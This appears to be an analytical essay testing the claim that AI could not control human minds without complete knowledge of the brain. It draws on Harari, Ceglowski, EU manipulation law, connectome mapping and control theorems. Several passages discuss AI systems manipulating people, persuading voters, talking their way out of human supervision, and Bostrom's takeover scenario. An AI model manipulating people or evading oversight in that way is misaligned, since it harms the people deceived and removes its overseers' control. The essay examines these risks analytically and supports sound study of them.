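# Whether influencing human minds requires understanding the brain

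## The argument that controlling minds requires complete knowledge of the brain

The prerequisite claim is that controlling human minds requires complete knowledge of how the brain works. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some people offer it as a reason not to worry. They argue that nobody understands the brain, so no machine that people build could learn to control a human mind. Fears about automated fraud, election campaigns run by software and an AI that talks its way out of human supervision all depend on a machine being able to steer people. The gaps in neuroscience are a reason to set those fears aside for now only if the prerequisite claim is true.

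Most of the current worry concerns large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Developers train these models on large amounts of text to produce language, then train them further to behave as intended. They can use this second stage, called post-training, to make a model more persuasive.

Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. To control a system, one must have a model of it: something that predicts how the system will respond to what one does.
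2. What produces human behaviour is the brain, so the model must describe the brain.
3. Partial knowledge of the brain is not enough.
4. No person or AI has complete knowledge of the brain, or soon will.

Therefore AI cannot control human minds.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Few neuroscientists would dispute premise 4, at least as it applies to people. Premise 2 moves from the claim that the brain causes behaviour to the claim that a model of behaviour must describe the brain. This step needs a further reason, because a model can sometimes leave out the underlying causes. Molecules produce everything that water does in a pipe, yet a plumber predicts the flow from the pressure and the width of the pipe. The argument depends most on premise 3. Without it, the most that follows is that partial knowledge of the brain gives partial control,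 which is much less reassuring.

### Harari's formula, and his later view

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has published something close to premise 2. At Stanford in April 2019, in a public conversation with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, he offered an equation, which appears in the transcript *Will AI enhance or hack humanity* from the Dukakis Institute:

B × C × D = HH

Yuval Noah Harari argued that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans. According to The Stanford Daily's *Fei-Fei Li and Yuval Noah Harari discuss humanizing artificial intelligence*, he said AI and computers were "just half the story" and the other half was knowledge from brain science and biology. Harari (2020) repeated the equation in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, with "AHH!" on the right-hand side. By hacking a person, he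 meant knowing that person's views, fears and weaknesses better than the person does, and so being able to predict and manipulate what they feel and decide. He told the audience that the Gestapo and the KGB would have liked to do this, but nobody then understood biology well enough or had the computing power and the data.

Because Harari multiplies his terms, a zero in any of them makes the whole product zero. A government with no biological knowledge could not hack anyone, however much data it collected, which agrees with the prerequisite claim. But multiplication also counts against premise 3. If complete biological knowledge is 1 and science has reached 0.1, the product is still a tenth of what it could be, and ten times as much data would make up the difference. Harari asked only for "enough" biology, and his standard was comparative. Stanford HAI's *Where Is Artificial Intelligence Taking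 Humanity?* reports his remark that an algorithm that understands me better than I understand myself can manipulate me. If people know themselves badly, a system could meet that standard with very little knowledge of neurons. Harari expected some corporations and governments to be hacking whole populations soon, whereas other people find comfort in the mystery of the brain.

Nobody has measured the terms of the equation, and Harari gave them no units, so it is best read as a slogan about what matters. It fits his own examples unevenly. He asked the Davos audience to imagine someone in San Francisco or Beijing who knows the medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in another country. That person could use the data for blackmail without any brain science. He also mentioned the algorithms of Facebook, Google, Netflix and Amazon, to which billions of people already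 left decisions about what to read, watch and buy. Only one of his cases uses biology. In it, a future North Korean state uses a bracelet to monitor citizens' heart rate, blood pressure and brain activity while they listen to the leader's speech. The bracelet detects anger but does not change it, and the state still relies on the gulag.

Three years later, Harari's argument no longer included the biological term. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk at a scientific conference, Harari (2023) held that an AI with command of language already "has all it needs" to surround people with illusions. He rejected the assumption in the film *The Matrix* that machines would first have to wire themselves into human brains, because prophets, poets and politicians had used stories to manipulate people and reshape societies for thousands of years without implanting chips. He also said that the longer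 someone talks with a chatbot, the more it learns about that person from the conversation and the better it can tailor its messages.

Harari did not withdraw the equation, and a defender could reply that chips concern access to the brain, while the equation concerns knowledge of it. Still, if language is all that an AI needs, B is unnecessary. But his evidence for the newer view is thin. Apart from the historical comparison, his main example of an AI's influence over a person is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and who lost his job over it. Harari asked what else AI could get people to do if it can get them to risk their jobs. Lemoine's case shows that a chatbot can affect what someone believes and does, but not that anyone could have chosen that outcome in advance or produced it again with a different engineer.

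### Ceglowski's cat

In October 2016, before the large language models behind today's chatbots existed, the software developer Maciej Ceglowski gave a talk in Zagreb that questioned whether an AI could get its way by talking. He published it on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He was replying to a book of the same name by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who lists social manipulation among six skills that an AI would have to master to take over the world. Ceglowski attacks a scenario in which a vastly intelligent machine builds a model of human emotion and intellect and uses it to talk people into giving it factories, custom DNA or a connection to the internet.

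Ceglowski replies with an example in which Stephen Hawking, then still alive, wants to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can model the animal's behaviour in his mind. But if the cat does not want to go in, his enormous advantage in intelligence does not help him, and it would not help even if he had spent his whole career studying feline motivation. Ceglowski anticipates the objection that Hawking's disability makes the example unfair, and points out that an AI on a server would have no body at all and would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. He then replaces Hawking with Einstein, who can at least grab the cat, and observes that grabbing has nothing to do with intelligence and that the cat might well win the struggle.

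Ceglowski's story of Hawking and the cat supports the idea that intelligence and knowledge may not be *sufficient* for control, but it leaves open whether they are necessary. Hawking cannot move the cat even though Ceglowski grants him as much knowledge of cats as a career can supply. It is therefore not obvious that the story supports the prerequisite claim, as people sometimes take it to. Only Ceglowski's closing remark comes closer to the four premises. He writes that, given a large enough gap in intelligence, there is no guarantee that an AI could "think like a human" any more than people can think like cats. But this is a doubt about simulating an unfamiliar mind, and a map of the human brain might or might not settle it.

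The example also overlooks the fact that owners do get cats into carriers. They put food at the back, or leave the carrier open in the hall for a week until the cat takes to sleeping in it. They know to do this from experience with cats, without knowing anything about the feline cortex. Hawking and his cat also share no language, whereas people routinely accept instructions, promises and lies from strangers. In the same talk, Ceglowski describes being influenced this way himself. He was driving home through Vermont at night, listening to a radio show about conspiracies, and pulled over because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

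He complained in 2016 that the technology of the day made it impossible to study AI risk by experiment. That has changed, at least for persuasion. Researchers now pay tens of thousands of people to argue with chatbots and measure how far their opinions move. His story of the cat and the carrier still circulates. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) retold it this June and recommended the talk to readers.

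### Necessary, sufficient, helpful

Harari's equation and Ceglowski's cat bear on different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

- Knowledge of the brain is *necessary* for control if nobody can control minds without it. A single clear case of control without such knowledge would refute this.
- It is *sufficient* if anyone who had it could control minds. Ceglowski's story tells against this, and so does Harari's equation, in which all the biology in the world comes to nothing without data and computing power.
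- It is *helpful* if, other things being equal, knowing more about the brain gives more control.

In the four-premise argument, premise 3 makes *complete* knowledge of the brain necessary. Evidence that brain knowledge helps does not establish that. Even if brain scans improve an advertiser's forecast of which commercial will sell, it does not follow that advertisers without scanners can't influence buyers. Similarly, genetics helped farmers a lot, but they had bred larger cattle and heavier wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was.

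A small change to Harari's equation brings out the difference. Let L stand for what a system can learn from people's language and behaviour, and write

(L + B) × C × D = HH

Now set B to zero. The product is L × C × D, which may be large. Brain knowledge still helps, since raising B raises the total, but nothing collapses without it. This is roughly the position that Harari had reached by 2023, though he never wrote it down this way. Whether B multiplies the other terms or is added to L is a question of fact, and much of the disagreement over the prerequisite claim comes down to it. (There is a third possibility, that L gives out at some level of control which only B could raise. That would rescue a weaker version of the claim.)

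### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and control

All of this has used the word "control" loosely, and the argument is only as good as its meaning. Four terms need separating.

*Influence* is any change that another agent or system causes in what a person believes, wants or does. *Persuasion* is influence through reasons, evidence or appeals that the person can inspect and reject. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses nearly the same test, and contrasts persuasion with manipulation, which deceives people instead of giving them reasons. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulation more broadly, counting a system as manipulative if it misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases and heuristics, the shortcuts people use in judgement. To cover both, *manipulation* can be defined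 as influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their ability to weigh reasons. *Control* is reliably bringing about a chosen behaviour across people and situations, even when people resist.

Persuasion and manipulation describe how someone is influenced, and control describes the result. The three don't form a scale running from persuasion through manipulation to control, because honest persuasion can control behavior more reliably than deception does. A fire marshal who truthfully announces a fire, for example, will empty a building far more reliably than most liars can get money out of people. Four cases test these distinctions.

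When an honest doctor tells a patient that her blood pressure is dangerous and that a certain drug would lower it, the doctor is persuading her. The patient probably can't check the pharmacology, but she can check the doctor's qualifications and record, and get a second opinion. Whether this remains persuasion also depends on the doctor's wording. "Ninety in a hundred patients survive this operation" and "ten in a hundred die of it" report the same fact, but a doctor who picks whichever version will get the patient to sign has begun to exploit a bias, even though every word is true.

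A slot machine need not deceive anyone. Players may know that the house wins on average and keep playing, because the machine influences them through a rhythm of near misses and small wins rather than through reasons. This would not count as manipulation if manipulation had to be hidden. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. It also discusses intent, which raises a second difficulty because the machine has none. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) lists incentives, intent, covertness and harm as factors to look for, and the manufacturer seems to fit these much better than the machine does. The same paper observes that a system whose outputs barely affect people will probably have no incentive to change people, whereas one that can influence them easily often will, because its rewards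 tend to depend on what they do. If even easy influence required complete knowledge of the brain, developers would have much less reason to fear that training could accidentally produce manipulation.

A con artist gives false reasons, which the victim examines and finds good, so the definition must include deception as well as bypassing people's judgement. Bernie Madoff and Elizabeth Holmes, whom Harari describes as superb storytellers who created little of real value, deceived people without needing a theory of the brain.

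A drugged drink is the case closest to neuroscience, because it acts directly on the brain and bypasses belief, desire and judgement. It counts as manipulation under the definition, and as a very crude form of control. But the poisoner only needs to know what effect each dose has. People drugged each other's drinks with alcohol and opium for centuries before anyone knew about receptors.

European law defines manipulation in a similar way. Article 5 of the EU AI Act begins with a ban on harmful manipulation. Its prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to Chaudhuri's *Playing with the Brain* (2025). *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists four conditions that must all hold: someone places an AI system on the market or uses it; the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; the objective or effect is to distort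 people's behaviour materially; and harm results or is reasonably likely. The full wording, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, specifies that the distortion works by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and that the harm is significant. The law therefore defines forbidden manipulation by technique and effect, and does not require a prosecutor to show what happened in anybody's neurons.

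The explanatory text that goes with the article does mention the brain. The European Commission's *Recital 29* gives machine-brain interfaces, along with virtual reality, as examples of what could make manipulation easier, because both allow more control over the stimuli that reach a person. That reason does not depend on knowledge of the brain. The recital also covers techniques that people are aware of and still cannot resist, which would include something like the slot machine, and it exempts lawful psychological treatment and ordinary advertising. *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, from the Institute for European Policymaking at Bocconi University, criticizes the ban as too narrow for a reason unrelated to neuroscience. It points out that a company can tune an endless feed for compulsive use with plain A/B testing, showing different versions to different users and keeping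 whichever works best. Article 5 does not apply because no AI is involved. Legislators and their critics are not authorities on what is technically possible, but they can describe manipulation precisely enough to ban it, or to criticize the ban, without a theory of the brain.

### Five scales of control

Control comes in degrees, and at least five things can vary independently.

- Size of effect: a slight change of opinion, or a person who empties a savings account.
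- Reliability: how often the attempt works, including on people who are trying to resist.
- Range of behaviours: whether the influencer can get only one act out of people or any act it chooses.
- Duration: minutes, or years.
- One person or averages: whether the influencer can bring about a chosen act in a particular individual, or can only shift the average of a crowd.

The last of these causes the most confusion when people read experiments. Simon describes a study with more than 42,000 British participants in which conversations with language models moved political attitudes by an average of around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That average could mean that everybody moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the rest did not move at all. The difference may not matter to a campaign that needs a few more votes, but it matters a great deal to someone who needs one particular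 guard to open a door.

Rough placings for the four cases, from common experience and not from measurement, look like this:

| Case | Size | Reliability | Range | Duration | One person or averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest doctor | Often large | Moderate; patients can refuse | Decisions about health | As long as the patient stays convinced | One person |
| Slot machine | Large for heavy players, nil for most passers-by | High for a few, low for the public | One act: playing on | Hours, or years of coming back | Averages |
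| Con artist | Large | Low; many targets walk away | Wide | Until the victim finds out | One person at a time |
| Drugged drink | Large | High, even against resistance | Very narrow | Hours | One person |

None of the four scores high on every measure. The drug is reliable, but its range is limited. It can put a banker to sleep, but it can't make him approve a particular loan. The con artist might get the loan approved, but only by the occasional banker.

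If "control" means the top of all five scales at once, the argument's conclusion is very likely true today. It is also true of every parent, advertiser and secret police force in history, though most of them still influenced people a good deal. If "control" means something less, such as moving enough voters to change a close election, the argument's users have to defend premise 3 at that level. It is hard to see why moving some voters would take complete knowledge of the brain when campaigns already do it with none. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to say how much control premise 1 refers to, and mean the same amount in the conclusion.

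## What it means to understand a brain, and how much is understood now

Premise 4, that nobody has complete knowledge of the brain or soon will, looks like the safest of the four, but how safe it is depends on what counts as complete knowledge. An anatomist might want a map of every cell and connection. A surgeon would want to know how to repair the brain when a part fails, and an advertiser would only need to know what a person will buy next. Someone could have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the other two.

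### Marr's cash register

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr set out a standard way to separate these kinds of knowledge, distinguishing three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. One of his examples was a cash register, which the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* still uses in teaching.

The *computational* level covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because the rules of addition fit what people expect of a bill. A shopper who buys nothing owes nothing. The total does not depend on the order in which the items are rung up, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. A shopper who returns an item gets its price back.

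The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it follows. The machine might use decimal digits, add the rightmost ones first and carry when a sum exceeds nine. The *implementation* level is the hardware, which is wires and transistors in a modern cash register and toothed wheels in an old one.

A description at one level does not determine the level below it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this multiple realizability. Many procedures add correctly, and many machines can carry out the same procedure. A shopkeeper can therefore know exactly what the register computes without knowing what is inside it. A mechanic could also list every wheel and still not realise that it adds. Columbia University's *David Marr's Concept of a Computational Theory* makes the same point about birds: nobody can explain how they fly by studying their wings without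 a theory of lift.

People who say that nobody knows how the brain works usually mean its physical workings, or how those workings produce thought. This is *mechanistic understanding*: knowing the parts of a system, what each does and how together they produce its behaviour. It is easy to confuse with two other abilities. A shopper who adds up the prices in her basket can *predict* the till's total to the penny without having looked inside the till. A cashier who has found that the drawer opens if she thumps it on the left has a *practical skill*, which requires neither arithmetic nor knowledge of how the drawer works.

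*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in software, makes a similar distinction. In its terms, a *simulation* matches a brain's outputs, while an *emulation* also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. It can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

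The diary example is a good reason to care about mechanism, because a model fitted to past behaviour can fail in situations unlike the ones it was fitted to. This matters less for control when the person seeking control chooses the situation. A fraudster who always rings with the same story about a frozen bank account only has to predict how people respond to that story, and he has already heard hundreds of responses.

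Neuroscientists can also predict neural activity without knowing the mechanism that produces it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network that one team trained on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to films it had not been trained on, and the team built it without a wiring diagram.

### A chip with nothing hidden

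Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used a computer chip to test how much someone with complete knowledge of a system's parts would understand about the system, a test that nobody can run on a brain.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. Another team had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out every connection. The resulting software copy is accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They simulated ten seconds of each and analysed the chip with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

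They began with the wiring, sorting transistors into types by their connections. This identified some real groups, such as the transistors that store the chip's state, but it also suggested several types of transistor, though the chip has only one.

Next they disabled transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and disabling any of another 1,565 made no difference. But 186 were each necessary for only one game. These transistors do small, general jobs, such as part of an addition, and aren't specific to any game. A similar result in an animal might lead someone to conclude that the cells involved were dedicated to a single behavior.

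The recordings were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, though the five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting it. Average activity within regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but on the chip these rhythms are by-products. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which collects results. For Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the switch between reading and writing memory.

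The methods found real structure, but none of them led to the explanation an engineering student can give, which is that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors: neurons are noisy, take far more inputs than transistors and came about by evolution. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenter can measure or change anything. A stronger objection is that their experiments covered only the start-up of three games and did not control which instructions the chip was executing. They concede that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had made the chip perform the same addition over and over. Someone who already suspected that the chip contained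 an adder could also have looked for one. Their conclusion is therefore about the approaches neuroscientists were using, and they do not claim that understanding is out of reach.

The study also bears on control, though that was not its subject. Someone who wanted to disable one game and leave the other two running would need only the list of 186 transistors, which was found by trial and error. Disabling a game is a limited form of control, but programmers in the 1980s could make this chip do nearly anything it was capable of because they knew its instruction set, a few dozen commands and what each one does. Many of them could not have drawn the circuit of an adder. Nobody has a manual like theirs for the brain, but theirs was enough to control the chip even though it described a level well above the transistors.

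### From the worm to the human brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The maps in this table are detailed enough to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest map | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans* | About 300 | Whole nervous system, 1986 | All |
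| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000, or 166,000 with the nerve cord | Female brain, 2024; male brain and nerve cord, 2026 | All |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 2025 | 0.2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 2024 | 0.00007% |

Mapping the nervous system of the worm, which has 302 neurons according to most textbooks, took fifteen years. The mappers traced each neuron through printed microscope images with coloured pens, because their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task. They also had to combine sections from five animals, so the wiring diagram does not describe any single worm. Later maps showed that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

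Software did most of the tracing for the fly, and people corrected it. In October 2024, FlyWire, a consortium of biologists, computer scientists and volunteers, published a map of a female's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of a male's entire central nervous system on 3 September 2026. ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* reports that the male map has about 125 million connections and 11,691 types of cell, 262 of which occur in only one sex.

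The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds 523 million synapses and about 120,000 neurons, nearly as many neurons as a fly's brain. The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them. A whole human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect connectome would not be an emulation. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all of these maps, show the shape of a neuron and where it touches others. They show very little of the chemistry, such as which signalling molecules a synapse releases, which receptors the receiving neuron has, and which channels make a cell quick or slow to fire. Without those details, nobody can tell from the map how strongly one neuron affects the next.

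Some signals do not use the wiring. Neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release, can drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender. Biologists have identified 461 neuropeptide-receptor pairs in the worm. To measure how this affects signaling, one team used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often did not travel as the anatomy predicted.

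Mapping also destroys the tissue, so a connectome records one brain at the moment of death, while learning changes connections throughout life. To see a brain at work, researchers have to record from it while it is alive, and recording lags far behind mapping. No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and recordings of the worm cover only about half.

As a result, forty years after the worm's wiring diagram appeared, nobody has a full working model of the worm. One of the best attempts, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of its neurons in a virtual body and reproduces its zigzag crawl towards food-like chemicals. It does not cover the worm's other behaviour, and no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides. Even without a full model, researchers have used trained software to steer living worms.

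### What the fly map can predict

The fly has given better results. In 2024, the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned an earlier version of the female map into a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. Every simulated neuron follows the same crude rule. It adds up its incoming signals, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the map, and used earlier predictions of whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. They had to set only the strength of a single synapse, which they kept the same throughout the brain. They adjusted it until activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons made a neuron that extends its feeding tube fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

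The team then used the model to predict which neurons respond when the fly tastes something or when something brushes its antennae, and which neurons matter for feeding and grooming. They tested the predictions in real flies by recording from neurons, silencing them and switching them on with light. Zanichelli and four colleagues, including Shiu, report that 91 per cent of 164 predictions were right. This is an impressive score for a model in which no neuron fires until someone stimulates it and chemical signals do little more than excite or inhibit. But the feeding and grooming circuits were among those biologists already understood best, so the team knew where to look. Predicting which neurons are involved in a fly's courtship or its memory of a lost fight would be a harder test.

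The fly model is evidence against premise 3. Shiu's team had very incomplete knowledge of the fly's brain, yet for many neurons they could predict how switching them on or off would affect the fly's behaviour. This result does not carry over to people, but the fly is one of the few animals in which such predictions can be tried.

So far, people have used the newer male map for more playful purposes. Within days of its release, the programmer Alex Wormuth connected a simulation of the network to the video game Doom. Others tried Super Mario 64, and Mario ran straight into walls (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). These demonstrations are weak evidence that the map is useful, though Leong takes them as validation, because the developers themselves decided which cells would stand for which game commands, as ilSoftware.it points out.

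### How long premise 4 will hold

If understanding a brain means having complete mechanistic knowledge of it, premise 4 is true today by a wide margin. Nobody has such knowledge even of a worm with 300 neurons. Surgeons can slide a probe into a person's cortex during an operation and record about a hundred neurons at once, usually for ten to twenty minutes.

"Or soon will" is harder to judge because AI has already changed the cost of mapping. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. The imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the emulation report's authors, now puts the whole job at about five years and $100 million. The saving would come partly from swelling the tissue and labelling neurons with protein barcodes,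 and partly from Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system that does much of the correcting. Nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at that price. The report's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, gives a budget of about $100 billion for a human brain.

Faster AI research may help least with recording from living brains. The same summary names experimental data, not hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Light scatters in living tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top millimetre or so of a mouse's brain, and analysis cannot recover a signal that never reached the lens. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest getting around this by learning how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, then applying that rule to larger brains using only their maps. AI might be very good at finding such a rule, but the rule may need molecular details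 that nobody is collecting. Researchers do not yet know which details matter, even in the worm.

The essayist once found brain emulation absurd but now expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades". He has spent a year on the question and talked to more than 50 researchers, but the timeline is still one enthusiast's estimate. AI systems that could run laboratories as well as analyse data might bring the date forward. He thinks a working emulation of a fly or larval fish could come within years, and that would be a better guide than any forecast.

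"Complete knowledge of the brain" could also mean knowledge of one mapped brain or of the brain of the person to be controlled, and this ambiguity matters more for control than the date does. The first human connectome will describe somebody who has died. If two worms of the same age can differ in nearly half their synaptic connections, that map would reveal little about the wiring of a living person whom someone wanted to control, and no present method could map that person's synapses without killing them. Anyone who insists on complete mechanistic knowledge of the individual can therefore defend premise 4 for a very long time, perhaps forever if small differences between brains grow as chaos theory would suggest. But this requirement makes premise 3 harder to defend, since con artists and advertisers have never had such knowledge of anyone.

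## Whether control requires a model of what is controlled

Few people question premise 1, that controlling a system requires a model that predicts its responses, and some mathematics supports it. The best-known result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wrote that they had changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". They also concluded that the brain must build models of its surroundings to keep its owner alive. If they were right, anyone who wants to control minds must model them, and the remaining question is what such a model has to contain.

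### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a regulator that faces a changing system. The system is in a state *s*, the regulator makes a response *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, *s* covers the bird's flight and the wind, *r* is what the hunter does, and *z* is a hit or a miss. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

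H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how varied the outcomes are. It is zero when the outcome is always the same, even if that outcome is bad. The proof assumes that each state has a fixed probability (though slow drift is acceptable), that *s* and *r* alone determine *z*, and that the regulator can respond directly to *s*. To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same spread of outcomes.

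Suppose that each night at bedtime, a small child is equally likely to be hungry, scared or restless, and a parent can offer milk, a night-light or a lullaby.

| Child's state | Milk | Night-light | Lullaby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Asleep | Crying | Crying |
| Scared | Crying | Asleep | Asleep |
| Restless | Playing | Playing | Asleep |

If a parent sings every night and the child sleeps two nights in three and cries on the other, the entropy of the outcome is about 0.92 bits. The entropy falls to zero if the child sleeps every night because the parent brings milk when the child is hungry, brings a night-light when the child is scared, and sings a lullaby when the child is restless.

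Conant and Ashby's proof shows that an optimal regulator, meaning one that minimises the entropy of outcomes, never lets one state lead to two different outcomes. Suppose a parent sometimes offers milk to a restless child and sometimes sings, so that the child sometimes plays and sometimes sleeps. By always choosing whichever response leads to the more common outcome, the parent would make the evenings more alike and lower the entropy. An optimal regulator can still vary its response when the outcome stays the same. A parent could toss a coin between a night-light and a lullaby whenever the child is scared, and the child would sleep either way. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity. Without it, each state has exactly one response, so the simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the system's state, r = h(s), which is all that "model" means in their title.

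A lookup table satisfies the theorem. The parent could write "hungry: milk; scared: night-light; restless: lullaby" on a card, and a babysitter who followed it would be a perfect regulator. But the card covers only three of the nine combinations in the table. The babysitter could not predict what would happen if she gave milk to a scared child, so she would lack what premise 1 calls a model. If lullabies worked every time, the card would read "sing", and a babysitter who never looked at the child would still count, under the theorem, as having a model of the child. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that theorems of this kind define an internal model so loosely that they are no evidence that an agent needs one.

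### Two repairs

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the original paper's title and summary are badly misleading, but that a better theorem is available. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he first assumes that the regulator can't observe the state directly. Suppose the parent can only hear the child through a wall. The best response then depends on how likely each state is given the noise, so two noises that indicate the same probabilities call for the same response. The parent will act *as if* working out the probabilities first. But a card that matched noises to responses would do equally well, so this still doesn't prove that there is a model.

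Wentworth makes a model necessary by having information arrive in stages and requiring the regulator to store as little of it as possible. Say the parent listens to the child at six o'clock and leaves a note for the babysitter, who will find out only later whether there is any milk, whether the night-light works and whether the neighbours object to singing. The best response depends on these circumstances. If they can vary enough, every difference in the child's probable state will matter in at least one case, so the note has to record how likely the child is to be hungry, scared or restless. If the note must also be as short as possible, it can contain nothing else. Under these conditions, a regulator that makes the best possible decisions has to store a real model, equivalent to the probability of each state given the evidence.

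Wentworth's repair makes premise 1 much more plausible, but it doesn't help premise 2. The note describes the child at the level that matters for choosing a response. A map of the child's neurons would matter only if it changed the probabilities in the note, and even then the shortest note would record the new probabilities, not the map.

Another repair keeps the claim that *every* good regulator has a model but changes what having a model means. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) count a regulator as good if, from a suitable start, it and its surroundings stay in acceptable conditions forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings. The observer takes a set of combined states of regulator and surroundings from which conditions always stay acceptable. The observer then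 treats the regulator as believing that its surroundings are in one of the states paired with its own current state in that set. A thermostat with its heater on might "believe" that the room is between 19 and 22 °C. As the regulator senses its surroundings and changes state, these attributed beliefs change as a reasonable person's would, though some information may be lost.

This theorem needs few assumptions and does not require the regulator to see everything, but it also applies to doorstops. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had advised designers to start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues conclude that this is unnecessary. If a doorstop has a model of a door, premise 1 is true, but anyone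 can meet its requirement.

### Agents that can reach many goals

Better support for premise 1 comes from asking what an agent must have learned if it can do many different things. The Google DeepMind paper *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in a world with a finite number of states. Each action moves the world from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can reach every state from every other, and it sees the current state completely. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, sometimes with a choice between sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

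The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate δ, which means that its chance of reaching any of these goals is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices alone then reveal the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If a transition happens half the time and the agent is half as successful as the best possible one, this bound is 0.1 when the agent can manage goals of 101 steps and 0.01 when it can manage goals of 10,001 steps. At two steps the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

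The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. A bookmaker could use a similar method to find out what a gambler knows about a bent coin, by offering a bet on either at most 60 heads in 100 tosses or more than 60, then changing the threshold until the gambler switched sides. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random simulated world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate. They were more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals.

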